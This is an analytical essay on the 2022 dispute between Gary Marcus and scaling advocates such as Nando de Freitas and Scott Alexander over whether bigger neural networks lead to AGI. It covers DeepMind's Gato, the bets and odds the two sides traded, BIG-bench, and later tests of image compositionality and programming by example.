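# Gary Marcus's "The New Science of Alt Intelligence" and the dispute over scaling to AGI

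## The exchange of May 2022 over DeepMind's Gato

In May 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus started a Substack newsletter with *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*, an essay against the idea that researchers can reach human-level AI mainly by making existing models bigger. Marcus had written the book *Rebooting AI* with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, and had argued for years that the field needed a change of method. He was replying to Nando de Freitas, a research director at DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory in London, and a co-author of the paper on its new system, Gato. Two days after Gato's release, de Freitas had announced on Twitter that the game was over.

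The game was the search for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Marcus takes AGI to mean AI at least as good, resourceful and wide-ranging as human intelligence. This standard is loose and has no agreed test, and de Freitas did not define the term.

Scaling means giving a model more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), more training data and more computation. Most of the large models of 2022 were transformers, neural networks that predict the next item in a sequence by weighing all the earlier items in their input. GPT-3, OpenAI's text generator, is a transformer with 175 billion parameters. By 2022 researchers knew that such language models improved fairly predictably as they grew, so some researchers thought scaling might be enough to reach AGI.

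Marcus's doubts concern two older ideas. Symbol manipulation is computing with explicit variables, rules and propositions, as ordinary software does. For example, a spreadsheet formula that adds two cells works for any two numbers. Compositionality is the ability to understand a whole from its parts and their relations. Someone who understands "a red cube on a blue cube" also understands "a blue cube on a red cube", and knows that the two differ. Marcus thinks neural networks are unreliable at compositionality, and he has long campaigned to bring symbol manipulation back into AI.

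### How Gato works

DeepMind presented Gato on 12 May 2022. *A Generalist Agent* (2022), the technical paper, describes one network that uses the same parameters for conversation, image captioning, Atari video games and block-stacking by a real robot arm. The researchers converted every kind of data into tokens, the numbered units that a transformer reads. They split text into numbered word fragments and each image into a row of small square patches. Button presses were already whole numbers. Joint torques, the turning forces in a robot's joints, vary continuously, so the researchers rounded each value to one of 1,024 numbered levels.

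A transformer with 1.18 billion parameters then learns to predict the next token in these sequences. In training, the researchers minimised this quantity:

L(θ) = − Σ m(l) · log p(s_l | s_1, …, s_(l−1); θ)

Here s_l is the token at position l, θ is the network's parameters, and p is the probability the network assigns to the correct token. The factor m(l) is 1 when the token is text or an action and 0 otherwise. Gato is therefore trained to predict the recorded player's next action or the next word, but not what the screen will show next.

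This is supervised learning, in this case by imitation. Most of the recordings of games and robots came from other AI agents that had each learned their own task by trial and error, which Gato did not do. According to DeepMind's announcement, also titled *A Generalist Agent* (2022), an operator can start Gato with a prompt such as a demonstration of the task. The environment then supplies a first observation, Gato produces an action one token at a time, the environment carries it out and returns a new observation, and the loop repeats. Gato can process at most 1,024 tokens of this history at once.

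Gato was small for its time. The Decoder's *Deepmind* compared Gato's 1.18 billion parameters with GPT-3's 175 billion and the 540 billion of Google's PaLM. The DeepMind team kept Gato small mainly because a larger network would have responded too slowly to control the robot arm.

### What the results show about generality

DeepMind scored the simulated control tasks on a scale where a random player gets 0% and the recorded expert gets 100%. Gato scored above 50%, the midpoint between random play and the expert, on more than 450 of its 604 tasks. Malay Mail (2022) incorrectly reported that on those tasks Gato outperformed an expert in more than half of cases.

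The 604 tasks are also less varied than they may seem. Of the 596 control tasks, 254 come from DeepMind Lab, a single collection of 3D environments. For chat and captions, the researchers gave samples instead of expert scores, and they conceded that the chat was often superficial or wrong. In *DeepMind's Gato*, AI Business highlighted that Gato had named Marseille as the capital of France one time and Paris another.

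Gato matched or beat the average human score on 23 Atari games, while a version that DeepMind trained only on Atari did so on 44. Gato was probably somewhat less skilled at each task because it shared one network among hundreds of them. The researchers took the gap as a sign that a larger Gato might do better. That is plausible, but the two versions were trained on different mixes of data, so comparing them cannot show the effect of size.

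DeepMind's researchers did test size directly in another experiment, with networks of 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters. After the same amount of training data, the larger networks performed better. This is the paper's main evidence for scaling, and it is good evidence that a bigger network imitates a large set of experts more faithfully. But the networks had seen all the tasks in training, so the experiment doesn't show whether a bigger network copes better with a new task. The range of sizes was also small. The largest network was about 15 times the size of the smallest, while GPT-3 was about 150 times the size of Gato.

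Performance on new tasks is the real test of generality, and the evidence on this is thin. The researchers kept four tasks out of the training data: swinging up a pole on a cart, an assembly job for a simulated arm, a foraging task in DeepMind Lab, and the Atari game Boxing. They then fine-tuned Gato on each task by training it further on demonstrations. For comparison, they did the same with networks trained on only part of the earlier data and with one trained on none of it.

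Earlier training helped on the cart and assembly tasks when it included closely related tasks. On the foraging task, even earlier training on data without control tasks helped somewhat. The researchers suggested that captioned photographs in the data helped because the task's DeepMind Lab images look fairly natural. On Boxing, a network with no earlier training did best. The researchers guessed that the game looks too different from everything else in the data.

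In *Gato’s Generalisation* (2022), the AI researcher Oliver Sourbut concluded from these curves that related practice speeds up learning, while unrelated practice does little and sometimes gets in the way, most of which machine-learning researchers already knew. He warned that he was playing devil's advocate. Sourbut suspected that Gato recognises which domain it is in and then switches to skills it has stored more or less separately, in which case it is no more general than the collection of experts it copied. He offered this as speculation and proposed experiments to test it. He also pointed out that DQN, an earlier DeepMind system, had learned Atari games from its own play with networks about a thousandth of Gato's size, though it needed a separate network for each game. He wrote that DeepMind would need more than four held-out tasks, and perhaps more than one held-out Atari game, to demonstrate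 that an agent generalises. That is fair, but so small a sample is also weak evidence against Gato, and Sourbut counted the single result on Boxing against it.

The most impressive transfer result came from the real robot. Gato had learned from recordings of an arm stacking a red block on a blue one. After the researchers fine-tuned it on 500 demonstrations of a new task, stacking blue on green, it succeeded 60% of the time. A network trained only on those 500 demonstrations succeeded 0.5% of the time. The earlier training clearly helped a great deal, but it included the same arm doing nearly the same job, so the result cannot show that playing Atari or captioning photographs made Gato better at stacking.

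In all of these tests, people had to supply demonstrations and retrain the network. The researchers would have preferred to show Gato a new task in its prompt, as users do with language models, but the demonstrations were too long to fit. By Sourbut's estimate, Gato's context of 1,024 tokens holds about 50 frames of an Atari game.

Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, distinguished a generalist AI from a general one in MIT Technology Review's *The hype around DeepMind’s new AI model misses what’s actually cool about it* (2022). Gato is a "generalist" because it can do many things, whereas a general AI could adapt to tasks unlike those in its training, and Andreas thought the field was still far from that. The article also credits Gato with learning its tasks together, a real advance over AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier game-playing program, which had to forget Go before it could learn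 chess.

### De Freitas's thread

The argument about AGI began on 13 May, when the journalist Tristan Greene published *DeepMind’s astounding new ‘Gato’ AI makes me fear humans will never achieve AGI* (2022) in The Next Web. Greene compared Gato to a games console that can store 600 games, rather than one game that people can play in 600 ways. He thought neither DeepMind nor OpenAI had solved the first problem on the way to AGI, building a system that learns new things without training. He concluded that AGI probably would not arrive "in our lifetimes".

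De Freitas linked to the article the next day and disagreed in a few short posts, which The Next Web reprinted in full. People remember the line "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!", but he followed it with more specific requirements. He wrote that models must become bigger, but also safer, more efficient in their use of computation and faster at producing output. They also need smarter memory, more modalities (kinds of input and output, such as sound or touch) and innovative data, which he wrote in capitals. The list ends with "on/offline", which presumably means learning both from live interaction and from recordings.

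Several of these items match limits DeepMind had just run into. It had kept Gato small because a larger model would have produced output too slowly, Gato's memory was too short to hold a demonstration, and it had learned only from recordings. De Freitas was proposing engineering work on a known design, and he expected it to be enough: "Solving these scaling challenges is what will deliver AGI".

Strictly, scaling alone would mean enlarging the kind of model that existed in 2022. De Freitas's list covers much more. The one piece of research he names as necessary is S4, which is a new component. It is a network design for very long sequences that works without the attention mechanism central to transformers. Read this broadly, his claim is more plausible than the slogan but also much harder to refute, since almost any later advance in neural networks could count as better memory or innovative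 data.

He also wrote that work on memory is needed but "Philosophy about symbols isn't". He described symbols as tools in the world and said that large networks have no trouble creating and manipulating them. If he is right, researchers don't need to build symbol manipulation into an AI system by hand, because a big enough network will learn it from data, much as people learn algebra. He gave no example or experiment to support this.

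De Freitas ends the thread by praising other researchers. He says that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, is right, and so is Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward), although de Freitas finds the lesson that Sutton called bitter to be sweet. De Freitas says he learned that lesson a decade earlier from Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning.

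The lesson comes from a short essay by Sutton (2019), *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton writes that over 70 years of AI, researchers have repeatedly built their own knowledge of a subject into programs. This helps at first, but then progress stalls, and a more general method that can use far more computation overtakes their approach. In 1997 massive search beat the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go 20 years later, and something similar happened in speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton attributes the pattern to the falling price of computation, and names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit. He says researchers should stop building in simple ideas about space, objects or symmetries, and build in only methods that can discover such things.

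This supports de Freitas against anyone who wants to write rules of thought into a machine by hand. It gives much less support to the view that a system like Gato is on the right track, because Gato learned by copying. In the interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutton about large language models. Sutton called it an open question whether they are a case of the bitter lesson, since they use massive computation but are also a way of putting in a great deal of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them eventually.

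### Marcus's answer

Marcus, who wrote that he had woken to the thread that morning, took it as an open statement of what many in the field believed. He calls the wider approach Alt Intelligence, a name he credits to Naveen Rao. It uses huge amounts of data, much of it derived from human behaviour, as a substitute for intelligence, and does not try to solve problems the way people do. Scaling was its dominant form in 2022. Marcus contrasts Alt Intelligence with the approach of AI's founders, such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, who looked to human thought for ideas.

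Marcus begins with errors made by recent models. When asked for a red cube on top of a blue cube, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 got the arrangement wrong. Flamingo, a DeepMind model that answers questions about pictures, failed badly in a conversation that Murray Shanahan of DeepMind published. Marcus found similar errors in the fine print on Gato. He grants that people make mistakes too, but says that if one of his children routinely made mistakes like these, he would take the child to a neurologist. These "discomprehending errors" remained even after training sets had grown from megabytes to gigabytes and networks from millions of parameters to trillions. Marcus thinks this might signal the need for a fundamental rethink.

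Marcus's examples are real, but he gives no error rates for small and large models, so a reader cannot tell whether such mistakes were becoming rarer as models grew, as a supporter of scaling would expect. He notes that DALL-E 2's predecessor did better on the cube prompt. Newer systems were evidently not always better, but the predecessor was also a neural network, so DALL-E 2's failure does not by itself show that neural networks are incapable of the task.

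Marcus uses the same picture against de Freitas's remark about symbols. He asks why, if large networks have no issue with symbols, the best of them fail on a description as simple as "red cube on blue cube". He adds that many enthusiasts for neural networks had spent decades arguing against symbols, and he thinks de Freitas passes over this history.

Marcus then turns to Sutton, who he thinks is nearly right about the past but whose view of the future he doubts. He argues that virtually all the world's software, from web browsers to spreadsheets, still depends on knowledge engineering, in which people write the relevant knowledge into the program. His best example is Flash Fill, Sumit Gulwani's spreadsheet feature that works out from a single example how a user wants to reformat a column. It uses classical programming techniques, and Marcus doubts that any pure deep-learning system could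 match it.

Flash Fill is a fair challenge to Sutton because it learns from very few examples. Browsers and word processors are weaker evidence, since Sutton was writing about which methods work best in AI research, and a browser does not have to discover anything. Marcus also says that Sutton attributes progress to more data, but Sutton's essay is about computation. The difference matters because a program that learns Go by playing against itself needs enormous computation but no human games.

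Marcus wrote that no AI system of 2022 came close to reading an arbitrary text well enough to model what its author meant, or to reasoning about an arbitrary problem. He traced the characteristic failures back to weaknesses described in two separate articles of 1988, and claimed that these weaknesses had survived 34 years of growth. In one article, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and that the neural networks of the day gave no reason to expect this. In the other, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Alan Prince criticised a network that learned the past tense of English verbs.

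Marcus concludes from this that success on a few problems with one strategy "in no way guarantees" success on all of them, and he calls it "sheer inductive folly" to think otherwise. This is hard to dispute as logic, and it does count against declaring victory. But the same logic applies to Marcus's case for a rethink. That case rests largely on networks having failed at something from 1988 to 2022, which does not guarantee that they would go on failing.

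Marcus concludes that to build AGI, researchers will have to learn from how humans reason, understand the physical world, and acquire language and complex concepts. He does not ask them to replicate the human mind, which has a poor memory and many biases. The Wright brothers, he says, did not copy birds but learned something about control from watching them fly. His demand is modest and vague, since the essay points to *Rebooting AI* for the rethink he has in mind and does not describe a design.

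Marcus hedges more than his reputation might suggest. He says there is nothing wrong in itself with pursuing Alt Intelligence, since nobody yet knows how to build a flexible mind. He writes that scaling "hasn't worked yet", but immediately admits that it might. He calls de Freitas's position "Scaling-Uber-Alles", then concedes that the name is "not entirely fair" because de Freitas knows that making models bigger is not enough. He cites Shanahan's doubt that scaling alone would produce human-level generalisation, and suggests that the best path to AGI "may" lie elsewhere. He sets no date by which scaling must succeed or fail. He drops his caution only in the last lines, where he calls it "sheer hubris" to believe that AGI can do without lessons from humans.

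Marcus comments that the thread's list of improvements contains nothing from psychology, linguistics or philosophy, "except, perhaps" the smarter memory. He does not say how much new machinery a memory would need before it stopped counting as scaling. Later in 2022, he described the opposing view as the hypothesis that AGI might arise from larger scale "without fundamental new innovation". He summed up de Freitas's recipe as more data, more efficiencies and bigger servers, leaving out the new kind of memory. Marcus wrote that de Freitas never replied.

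## What Marcus predicted and how others replied in 2022

The Alt Intelligence essay gave no probabilities and proposed no test. By the end of June 2022, Marcus had published both probabilities and a rough account of the "rethink" he wanted, largely because the blogger Scott Alexander pressed him. Some of the other researchers who replied shared his doubts about scaling but not his belief in symbols.

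### Researchers who shared the doubt

Murray Shanahan, who worked at DeepMind, was sceptical but left open whether scaling would be enough. The Decoder quoted his reaction to Gato: "Maybe scaling is enough. Maybe." He saw little in Gato to suggest that it was, and was thankful that DeepMind was "working in multiple directions".

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist and a pioneer of deep learning, went further in a thread on 17 May. The Decoder's *General AI through scaling* contrasted it with de Freitas's. LeCun rejects the term AGI because even humans are specialised, and prefers "human-level AI". He wrote that scaling is necessary but not sufficient, because the field lacks fundamental concepts. He added that nobody knows how many are missing or can predict how long the work will take.

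LeCun listed abilities that machines still lacked. They needed to learn how the world works by observing it, as babies do, and to learn how their own actions can change it. They needed abstract representations that let them predict far ahead, and a way to handle a partly unpredictable world. They also needed to plan by predicting the effects of a series of actions and by breaking complex tasks into subtasks. Gato was trained only by imitation, which did little to encourage most of these abilities.

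LeCun wanted all of it to be compatible with gradient-based learning, the standard way to train a neural network. The training program calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the error, then adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. This suits quantities that vary smoothly better than hand-written rules that either apply or don't. In his thread, LeCun mentions explicit symbol manipulation only as something that "others believe" is necessary. Choe (2022), in *AGI vs. Human-Level AI*, agreed with most of the list but questioned this condition, because evolutionary methods can be powerful without gradients.

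Later that year, the philosopher Jacob Browning and LeCun wrote in *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence* that the real debate was whether people must build symbol manipulation into a machine or the machine can learn it. They agreed with Marcus that scaling alone could not produce human-like intelligence. But they thought a hand-built symbolic module might become a bottleneck for a network that could find better solutions by itself.

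In *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, Marcus replied that a system might of course learn to manipulate symbols, though he thought some innate basis for it more likely. He counts any system that uses both symbols and neural networks as a hybrid, wherever the symbols came from. This definition is reasonable, but it makes his prediction about symbols easier to fulfil. If a large network learned algebra from data alone, both Marcus and de Freitas could cite it as support for their views.

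De Freitas came closest to replying in an exchange with Alex Dimikas, a machine-learning researcher, in a press report that ArnoldIT's *Google* (2022) quotes. Dimikas asked how far Gato was from passing a real Turing test, in which a person cannot tell the machine from a human. De Freitas answered "Far still". His "game over" presumably meant that researchers knew how to reach AGI, not that they were close to it.

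### Whether fixed mistakes count against a limit

Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, challenged the way Marcus used examples. In *My Bet*, he reran nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed in Marcus's tests, this time on OpenAI's latest version of GPT-3. For a prompt about putting two trophies on a table and then adding another, GPT-2 had produced a total of five, while the new model produced three. He judged that the new model got between five and seven of the nine right. He then tried six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, and gave the new model 4.5 out of six.

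Alexander drew a general pattern from this, in which Marcus shows that a model fails at something trivial, a bigger model does it a year or two later, and Marcus finds something slightly harder. So a list of failures is weak evidence of a limit. Alexander stressed that the pattern does not prove Marcus wrong, because a programmer could fix one silly behavior in ELIZA, a primitive early chatbot, and it would still be nowhere near real intelligence.

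In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus accepted that models had become more likely to get any given example right, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3. But he saw no reason to think they had gained a model of the world to reason with, which he believes they lack. He cared about "general phenomena" such as poor physical and social reasoning and losing track of objects, and he didn't think any system of 2022 had overcome them.

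Ernest Davis spotted a flaw in Alexander's method. Alexander had retested only the prompts that the older model failed, so he could not have noticed any on which the newer model did worse. Retesting only failures is also misleading because these models' output is partly random. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, it will get about half of its failed questions right on a second try without any change to the model. Davis reran all the questions from an article he and Marcus had published in 2020. He found fewer absurd answers and some corrected ones, but also some that had got worse.

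Alexander thought the newer model was a bigger GPT-3, but Marcus identifies it as InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 further on human feedback. So even the real part of the improvement is weak evidence about the effect of scaling alone.

Marcus's evidence was also thin. OpenAI had not given him and Davis the access they requested in 2020, so they tried about 150 examples on GPT-3 through someone else's access. They tested only 14 on DALL-E 2, through the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Marcus conceded that this could give them only "a pretty good hunch".

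In a second essay, *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander argued that reasoning may come in degrees. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right compared with GPT-3's 63%, and argued that nobody thinks a five-year-old lacks a part of the brain that adults have. He suggested that simple pattern-matching may deepen into a model of the world as a network grows. GPT-2 had about a billion parameters and GPT-3 about 100 billion, while the human brain might have the equivalent of 100 trillion, a figure he called irresponsible. Using made-up percentages, he asked why a later GPT shouldn't solve all reasoning problems if GPT-2 could solve 20% of them and GPT-3 could solve 40%. He put his confidence in the theory at close to 50-50.

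Alexander and Marcus were extrapolating from the same few models, but Alexander focused on the mistakes that had disappeared and Marcus focused on the kinds that remained. A score that has risen from 20% to 40% might reach 100% or level off at 60%. Browning and LeCun argued much as Alexander did, advising readers not to "mistake hurdles for walls", and Marcus called this "a weak induction".

Marcus also expected trouble because the networks are weak at compositionality, which he argued shows in situations unlike their training data. His example was Minerva, Google's mathematics model, which scored 50% on a hard high-school exam but struggled to multiply four-digit numbers. His explanation is better than a list of failures because it predicts where the errors will be.

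Alexander also expected new models to fail somewhere, so one more failure would not show whether he or Marcus was right. For that reason, he declined Marcus's offer to bet that Marcus and Davis could find many failures in GPT-4 within a day. Retesting published prompts would not settle the dispute either, because developers may have trained models on them. A fair test would fix the kinds of problem and their difficulty in advance, use new examples each time, and compare models that differ only in size. An error rate that kept falling towards the human rate, even on unfamiliar combinations, would favour Alexander, while one that levelled off well above the human rate would favour Marcus.

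Marcus weakened his own position when he wrote that it might take three paragraphs to break GPT-4 instead of one, because a model that fails only on longer and longer problems is getting better at reasoning. Alexander applied part of the fair test in 2025, in *Open Thread 390*. Marcus had objected that an image model might have trained on old prompts, and Alexander pointed to its success on other prompts of about the same difficulty.

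### The odds each man gave

Alexander ended his second essay with five propositions and a probability for each. Marcus answered all five in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*

| Alexander's proposition | Alexander's odds | Marcus's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Before 2030, someone will release a deep-learning language model "significantly better than the current state of the art, by Gary Marcus' admission". | 97% | Basically agreed |
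| 2. Before 2030, someone will release one that "makes few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning problems". It might, for example, beat a ten-year-old. | 66% | Too vague, because a hybrid with a dozen mechanisms could qualify |
| 3. "When we finally get something that most people agree is AGI", it will be "a descendant in some important way" of GPT-3's kind of deep learning. | 90% | Too vague, because a half-symbolic system could qualify |
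| 4. Proposition 3 is true, and AGI will not include "a further paradigm shift centering around deliberate human addition" of Marcus's kind of neurosymbolic system. Other shifts are possible. | 66% | Accepted as a bet, at 20% |
| 5. AGI will include no "further paradigm shifts at all, beyond the bare minimum" for handling more than short text, such as sensors or larger attention windows. | 40% | Accepted as a bet, at 10% |

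Marcus put the probability that AI needs a paradigm shift at 90% and the probability that it needs symbol manipulation at 80%. He calculated Alexander's corresponding figures, 60% and 34%, by subtracting the last two rows from 100%.

The 34% is probably a little high. Proposition 4 would also be false if AGI did not descend from GPT-3's kind of deep learning, and Alexander gave that a 10% chance. His odds on a descendant of GPT-3 with deliberately added symbols are therefore 90% − 66% = 24%, which puts his total for symbols between 24% and 34%. Alexander was also predicting what the first AGI will contain, while Marcus was estimating what AGI needs. Engineers might add symbols for convenience even if AGI does not need them.

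By these numbers, Alexander thought a paradigm shift was more likely than not. He and Marcus disagreed much more about symbols than about whether existing methods were enough.

Marcus also gave odds below 20% of reaching AGI and reliable reasoning with "scaling and CNNs + RNNs + Transformers alone". CNNs (convolutional networks) apply the same small filters across an image, and RNNs (recurrent networks) read a sequence one step at a time while carrying a memory forward. Together with transformers, they made up most of the deep learning of 2022. The estimate is his clearest prediction about scaling alone, because he named the components and excluded everything else.

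Marcus wrote "challenge accepted" for propositions 4 and 5, but he and Alexander apparently never settled terms. In *Open Thread 228*, Alexander noted Marcus's complaint that he had never claimed GPT's failures "prove" anything. In a longer extract in Astral Codex Ten Scene Wiki's *Gary Marcus*, Alexander compared their odds and remarked that Marcus had tweeted about him 23 times in six days. Alexander took this as a sign that he should stop, and said he would do so immediately.

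Nobody had named a stake or a judge, and the propositions have no deadline. They are to be judged only when most people agree that AGI exists. In contrast, Marcus and Brundage (2024) agreed on a list of tasks and a date in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*

### What would count as a paradigm shift

Marcus based his definition of a paradigm shift on a tweet by Antonio Valerio Miceli-Barone, an Edinburgh researcher who had asked the field for falsifiable predictions. The tweet summed up current methods, and Marcus counted anything outside that summary as a shift. GPT-3 does not qualify, because it is "pretty much just GPT-2 but bigger". Marcus would count a move to systems in which a language model is only one component, such as a system with a memory where it can write down symbolic propositions and read them back. If that memory recorded the capital of France, the system could look it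 up and get the same answer every time, whereas Gato had given both Paris and Marseille.

Marcus said he would feel "particularly vindicated" if the new design connected neural networks to traditional symbolic tools, as AI21 had done in its MRKL system. He admitted that he could be right that the field needs a shift but wrong about which one. He gave odds of 90% for some shift and 80% for symbols, which implies about a 10% chance of that outcome. A change in methods would therefore support his case against scaling alone without showing that he was right about symbols.

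This criterion makes the thesis easier to check, because it is easier for outsiders to examine a system's design than to decide whether it truly understands. The line between scaling and a shift in design is still unclear, though. A reader commenting on the essay asked whether Memorizing Transformers, a recent design with an external memory for longer contexts, already counted as a shift. De Freitas would probably have called it scaling, since "smarter memory" was on his list. Alexander might not have counted it as a shift either, since his fifth proposition allows larger attention windows.

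Aaronson asked Marcus to name tasks that even a "GPT-10" would fail without new ideas. Marcus answered with a public pledge about AI's ability to understand novels and films.

### The BIG-bench results

Marcus supported his odds with BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks that more than 400 researchers had just published to test the limits of language models. He emphasised a phrase from its conclusion, that progress "will require new approaches, rather than scale alone". According to *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), a thesis by one of those researchers, scores rose with model size but remained poor, in absolute terms and compared with human scores. Scores improved gradually on tasks that depend on knowledge, but suddenly, at a particular model size, on many tasks that need several steps.

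The thesis author's task gave Marcus a very strong example. The model reads two rows of emojis that stand for coloured shapes and picks which of five sentences is true of both. Guessing would score 20%. Google's PaLM scored 19.0% with 8 billion parameters, 19.9% with 62 billion and 21.9% with 540 billion, while people averaged about 37% and the best scored 100%.

Other tasks had the opposite result. The same three sizes of PaLM scored 15.0%, 26.7% and 90.0% at describing what a line of code does, while people averaged 60.6%. The largest PaLM beat the average person on at least 14 of the 24 tasks compared, though it rarely matched the best person.

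BIG-bench showed in 2022 that larger models had not done better on every task. It was much weaker evidence of a permanent limit, because some scores had risen sharply after improving slowly at first. Later models came close to perfect scores on many of the harder tasks, and Epoch AI, in *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), declared the usual approach to such tests obsolete. But the later models differed from PaLM in more than size, so their scores cannot show that PaLM only needed to be bigger.

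### Pinker's objection to "general intelligence"

The psychologist Steven Pinker questioned the goal itself. Aaronson (2022) published their exchange as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* shortly before starting a year's work at OpenAI. Pinker separates the scientific question of whether people think as GPT-3 does from the engineering question of whether bigger models are the way to better AI. He thinks Marcus and Davis's examples bear mainly on the scientific one. GPT-3 had trained on half a trillion words, which Pinker equates to 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children speak fairly well after three years. This is good evidence that GPT-3 doesn't learn as children do, but it doesn't settle the engineering question, since, as Pinker points out, aeroplanes don't fly as birds do either.

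Pinker considers the engineering question ill-conceived if its aim is AGI, because he finds the idea of "general intelligence" meaningless. He argues that definitions such as "smarter than humans in every way" are circular because they don't explain "smarter", and that others describe a magical power to solve any problem. He would define intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. On that view, there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and there is no reason to care whether the best self-driving car is also a good babysitter.

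Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of superintelligence, but he gave the example of an AI that responds to everything as Albert Einstein would and thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours. He argued that almost anyone would call this AI superintelligent, so whether people can build one is an engineering question.

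Pinker answered that current AI was not heading towards a copy of Einstein, and that Einstein was not a genius about world government. He added that extra speed helps little when the number of possible theories grows exponentially, and that experiments would take just as long. Aaronson replied that the imagined AI already has Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts through those theories before it is sped up.

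Aaronson's example shows that a machine could be extraordinarily capable without anyone having defined intelligence, but not that larger language models lead to such a machine, which he said nobody knew. Pinker's objection is a bigger problem for the bets, because people who disagree about what general intelligence is could look at the same machine and disagree about who had won. Alexander's last three propositions depend on something "most people agree is AGI", and Marcus himself wrote "AGI (whatever that is)" in the essay where he gave his odds.

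## Evidence from tests and bets with terms fixed in advance

The bets that Alexander and Marcus discussed in 2022 would have paid out only once most people agreed that AGI existed. Other bets named tasks and a date, and one of them has a result. These bets are better evidence about what AI can do than successes or failures picked afterwards, but they are weaker evidence about scaling because hardly any of them restrict how the winning system is built.

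### The bet on image compositionality

In May 2022, Marcus gave the example of DALL-E 2 failing to put a red cube on top of a blue cube. Alexander had run into the same weakness when he tried to make stained-glass pictures, and he guessed that a slightly better language model would fix most of it. A reader called Vitor thought a true solution was "AI-complete", meaning as hard as AGI, and in June 2022 the two bet $100.

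Alexander gave the terms in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, on Astral Codex Ten. On 1 June 2025, the bettors would give five prompts to the best image generator available and make ten images for each. Alexander would win if at least three prompts produced at least one image with every detail right. The prompts asked for a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in its mouth, a man looking at a cat wearing a top hat, a child on a llama with a bell on its tail, an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, and a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball. Each prompt also specified a style, such as stained glass or pixel art.

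DALL-E 2 scored zero. It usually drew the right things but attached properties to the wrong ones, for example by putting the lipstick on the astronaut.

Three months later, Alexander announced that he had won. By his count, Google's Imagen got three prompts right, although he had to ask for robots because it would not generate people. He called this some evidence that "simple scaling and normal progress" were enough for gains in compositionality. Readers objected, so Edwin Chen of Surge, a company that supplies human ratings of AI output, asked his professional raters to judge the images. They accepted only the cat. The llama's bell looked more like a globe, and the robot did not look much like a farmer. Alexander withdrew his claim, and the bet stayed open.

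Alexander reported the later results in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. In January 2024, Surge gave OpenAI's DALL-E 3 two out of five. On 1 June 2025, ChatGPT 4o got all five right, each on the first try, and Gwern, the judge named in the terms, agreed that Alexander had won.

The terms were lenient. A model with an independent one-in-ten chance of drawing a scene correctly on each try would have a 65% chance of at least one success in ten tries, and about a 77% chance of winning the bet. A narrow win could have come from an unreliable model, but 4o did much better than the terms required. A model that drew each scene correctly half the time would get all five right on the first try only about 3% of the time.

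In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won but denied that AI had mastered compositionality. The five prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them. Within minutes, he found new prompts that GPT-4o failed. One asked for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. The model got it wrong in all four attempts. He predicted that such examples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

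Marcus is right that five prompts can't establish a general ability. But training on the published prompts probably doesn't fully explain 4o's success, because he also reported that it handled a new combination of similar difficulty, in which a nightclub scene showed a scientist with a red basketball balanced on a blue frisbee. His harder prompt also tests more than the ability to combine parts, since training images include very few five-legged dogs.

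Alexander also found that 4o failed when he asked for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven holding a key. He compared this to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once, but admitted that he could not prove it. If he is right, the number of details a model can handle should keep rising, whereas Marcus's view implies that unusual combinations should keep causing trouble even when they are short. A play-money prediction market, *In 2028, will Gary Marcus still be able to get LLMs to ...*, tests a stricter version of Marcus's forecast, though for chatbots' answers rather than pictures. It requires three extremely obvious questions that an average teenager could answer but a leading chatbot gets wrong at least half the time. Traders at one point put the chance at 43%.

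The winning model had a different design from DALL-E 2. DALL-E 2 is a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and removes it in steps until a picture remains. OpenAI's documentation for 4o describes its image generator as autoregressive, meaning it builds a picture piece by piece, with each piece depending on the earlier ones. The generator is also part of the same model that handles the conversation. The result therefore shows a large gain in capability, but not that enlarging the 2022 design would have produced it. It fits de Freitas's broader list better, since he wanted more modalities. It doesn't support Marcus's case for symbols either, because OpenAI replaced one kind of neural network with another.

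### Flash Fill

The essay's other concrete challenge was for pure deep learning to match Flash Fill, a spreadsheet feature. If a user types the initials for the first entry in a column of full names, Flash Fill searches a small programming language for short programs that turn that name into those initials. It then ranks the programs and runs the best one on the other names. Researchers call this programming by example.

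Li and Ellis (2024), in *Is Programming by Example Solved by LLMs?*, tested language models on such problems with lists, text and simple graphics. Ordinary models did poorly, but models that Li and Ellis had fine-tuned for the task did much better, provided that the test problems resembled the training problems. Marcus's doubt was therefore reasonable in 2024 for ordinary language models, but much less so for fine-tuned ones.

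Even if this approach succeeded completely, people could still dispute whether it was "pure". The network proposes programs, and ordinary software runs each one on the user's examples and discards any that give the wrong answer. Learning has replaced the hand-written search, as Sutton would have expected. But running and checking a program is symbol manipulation, so Marcus could fairly call the system a hybrid. Language models have become far better at writing code since 2024, and current ones would probably solve most everyday Flash Fill problems. If they did so by writing and running programs, the same dispute would arise.

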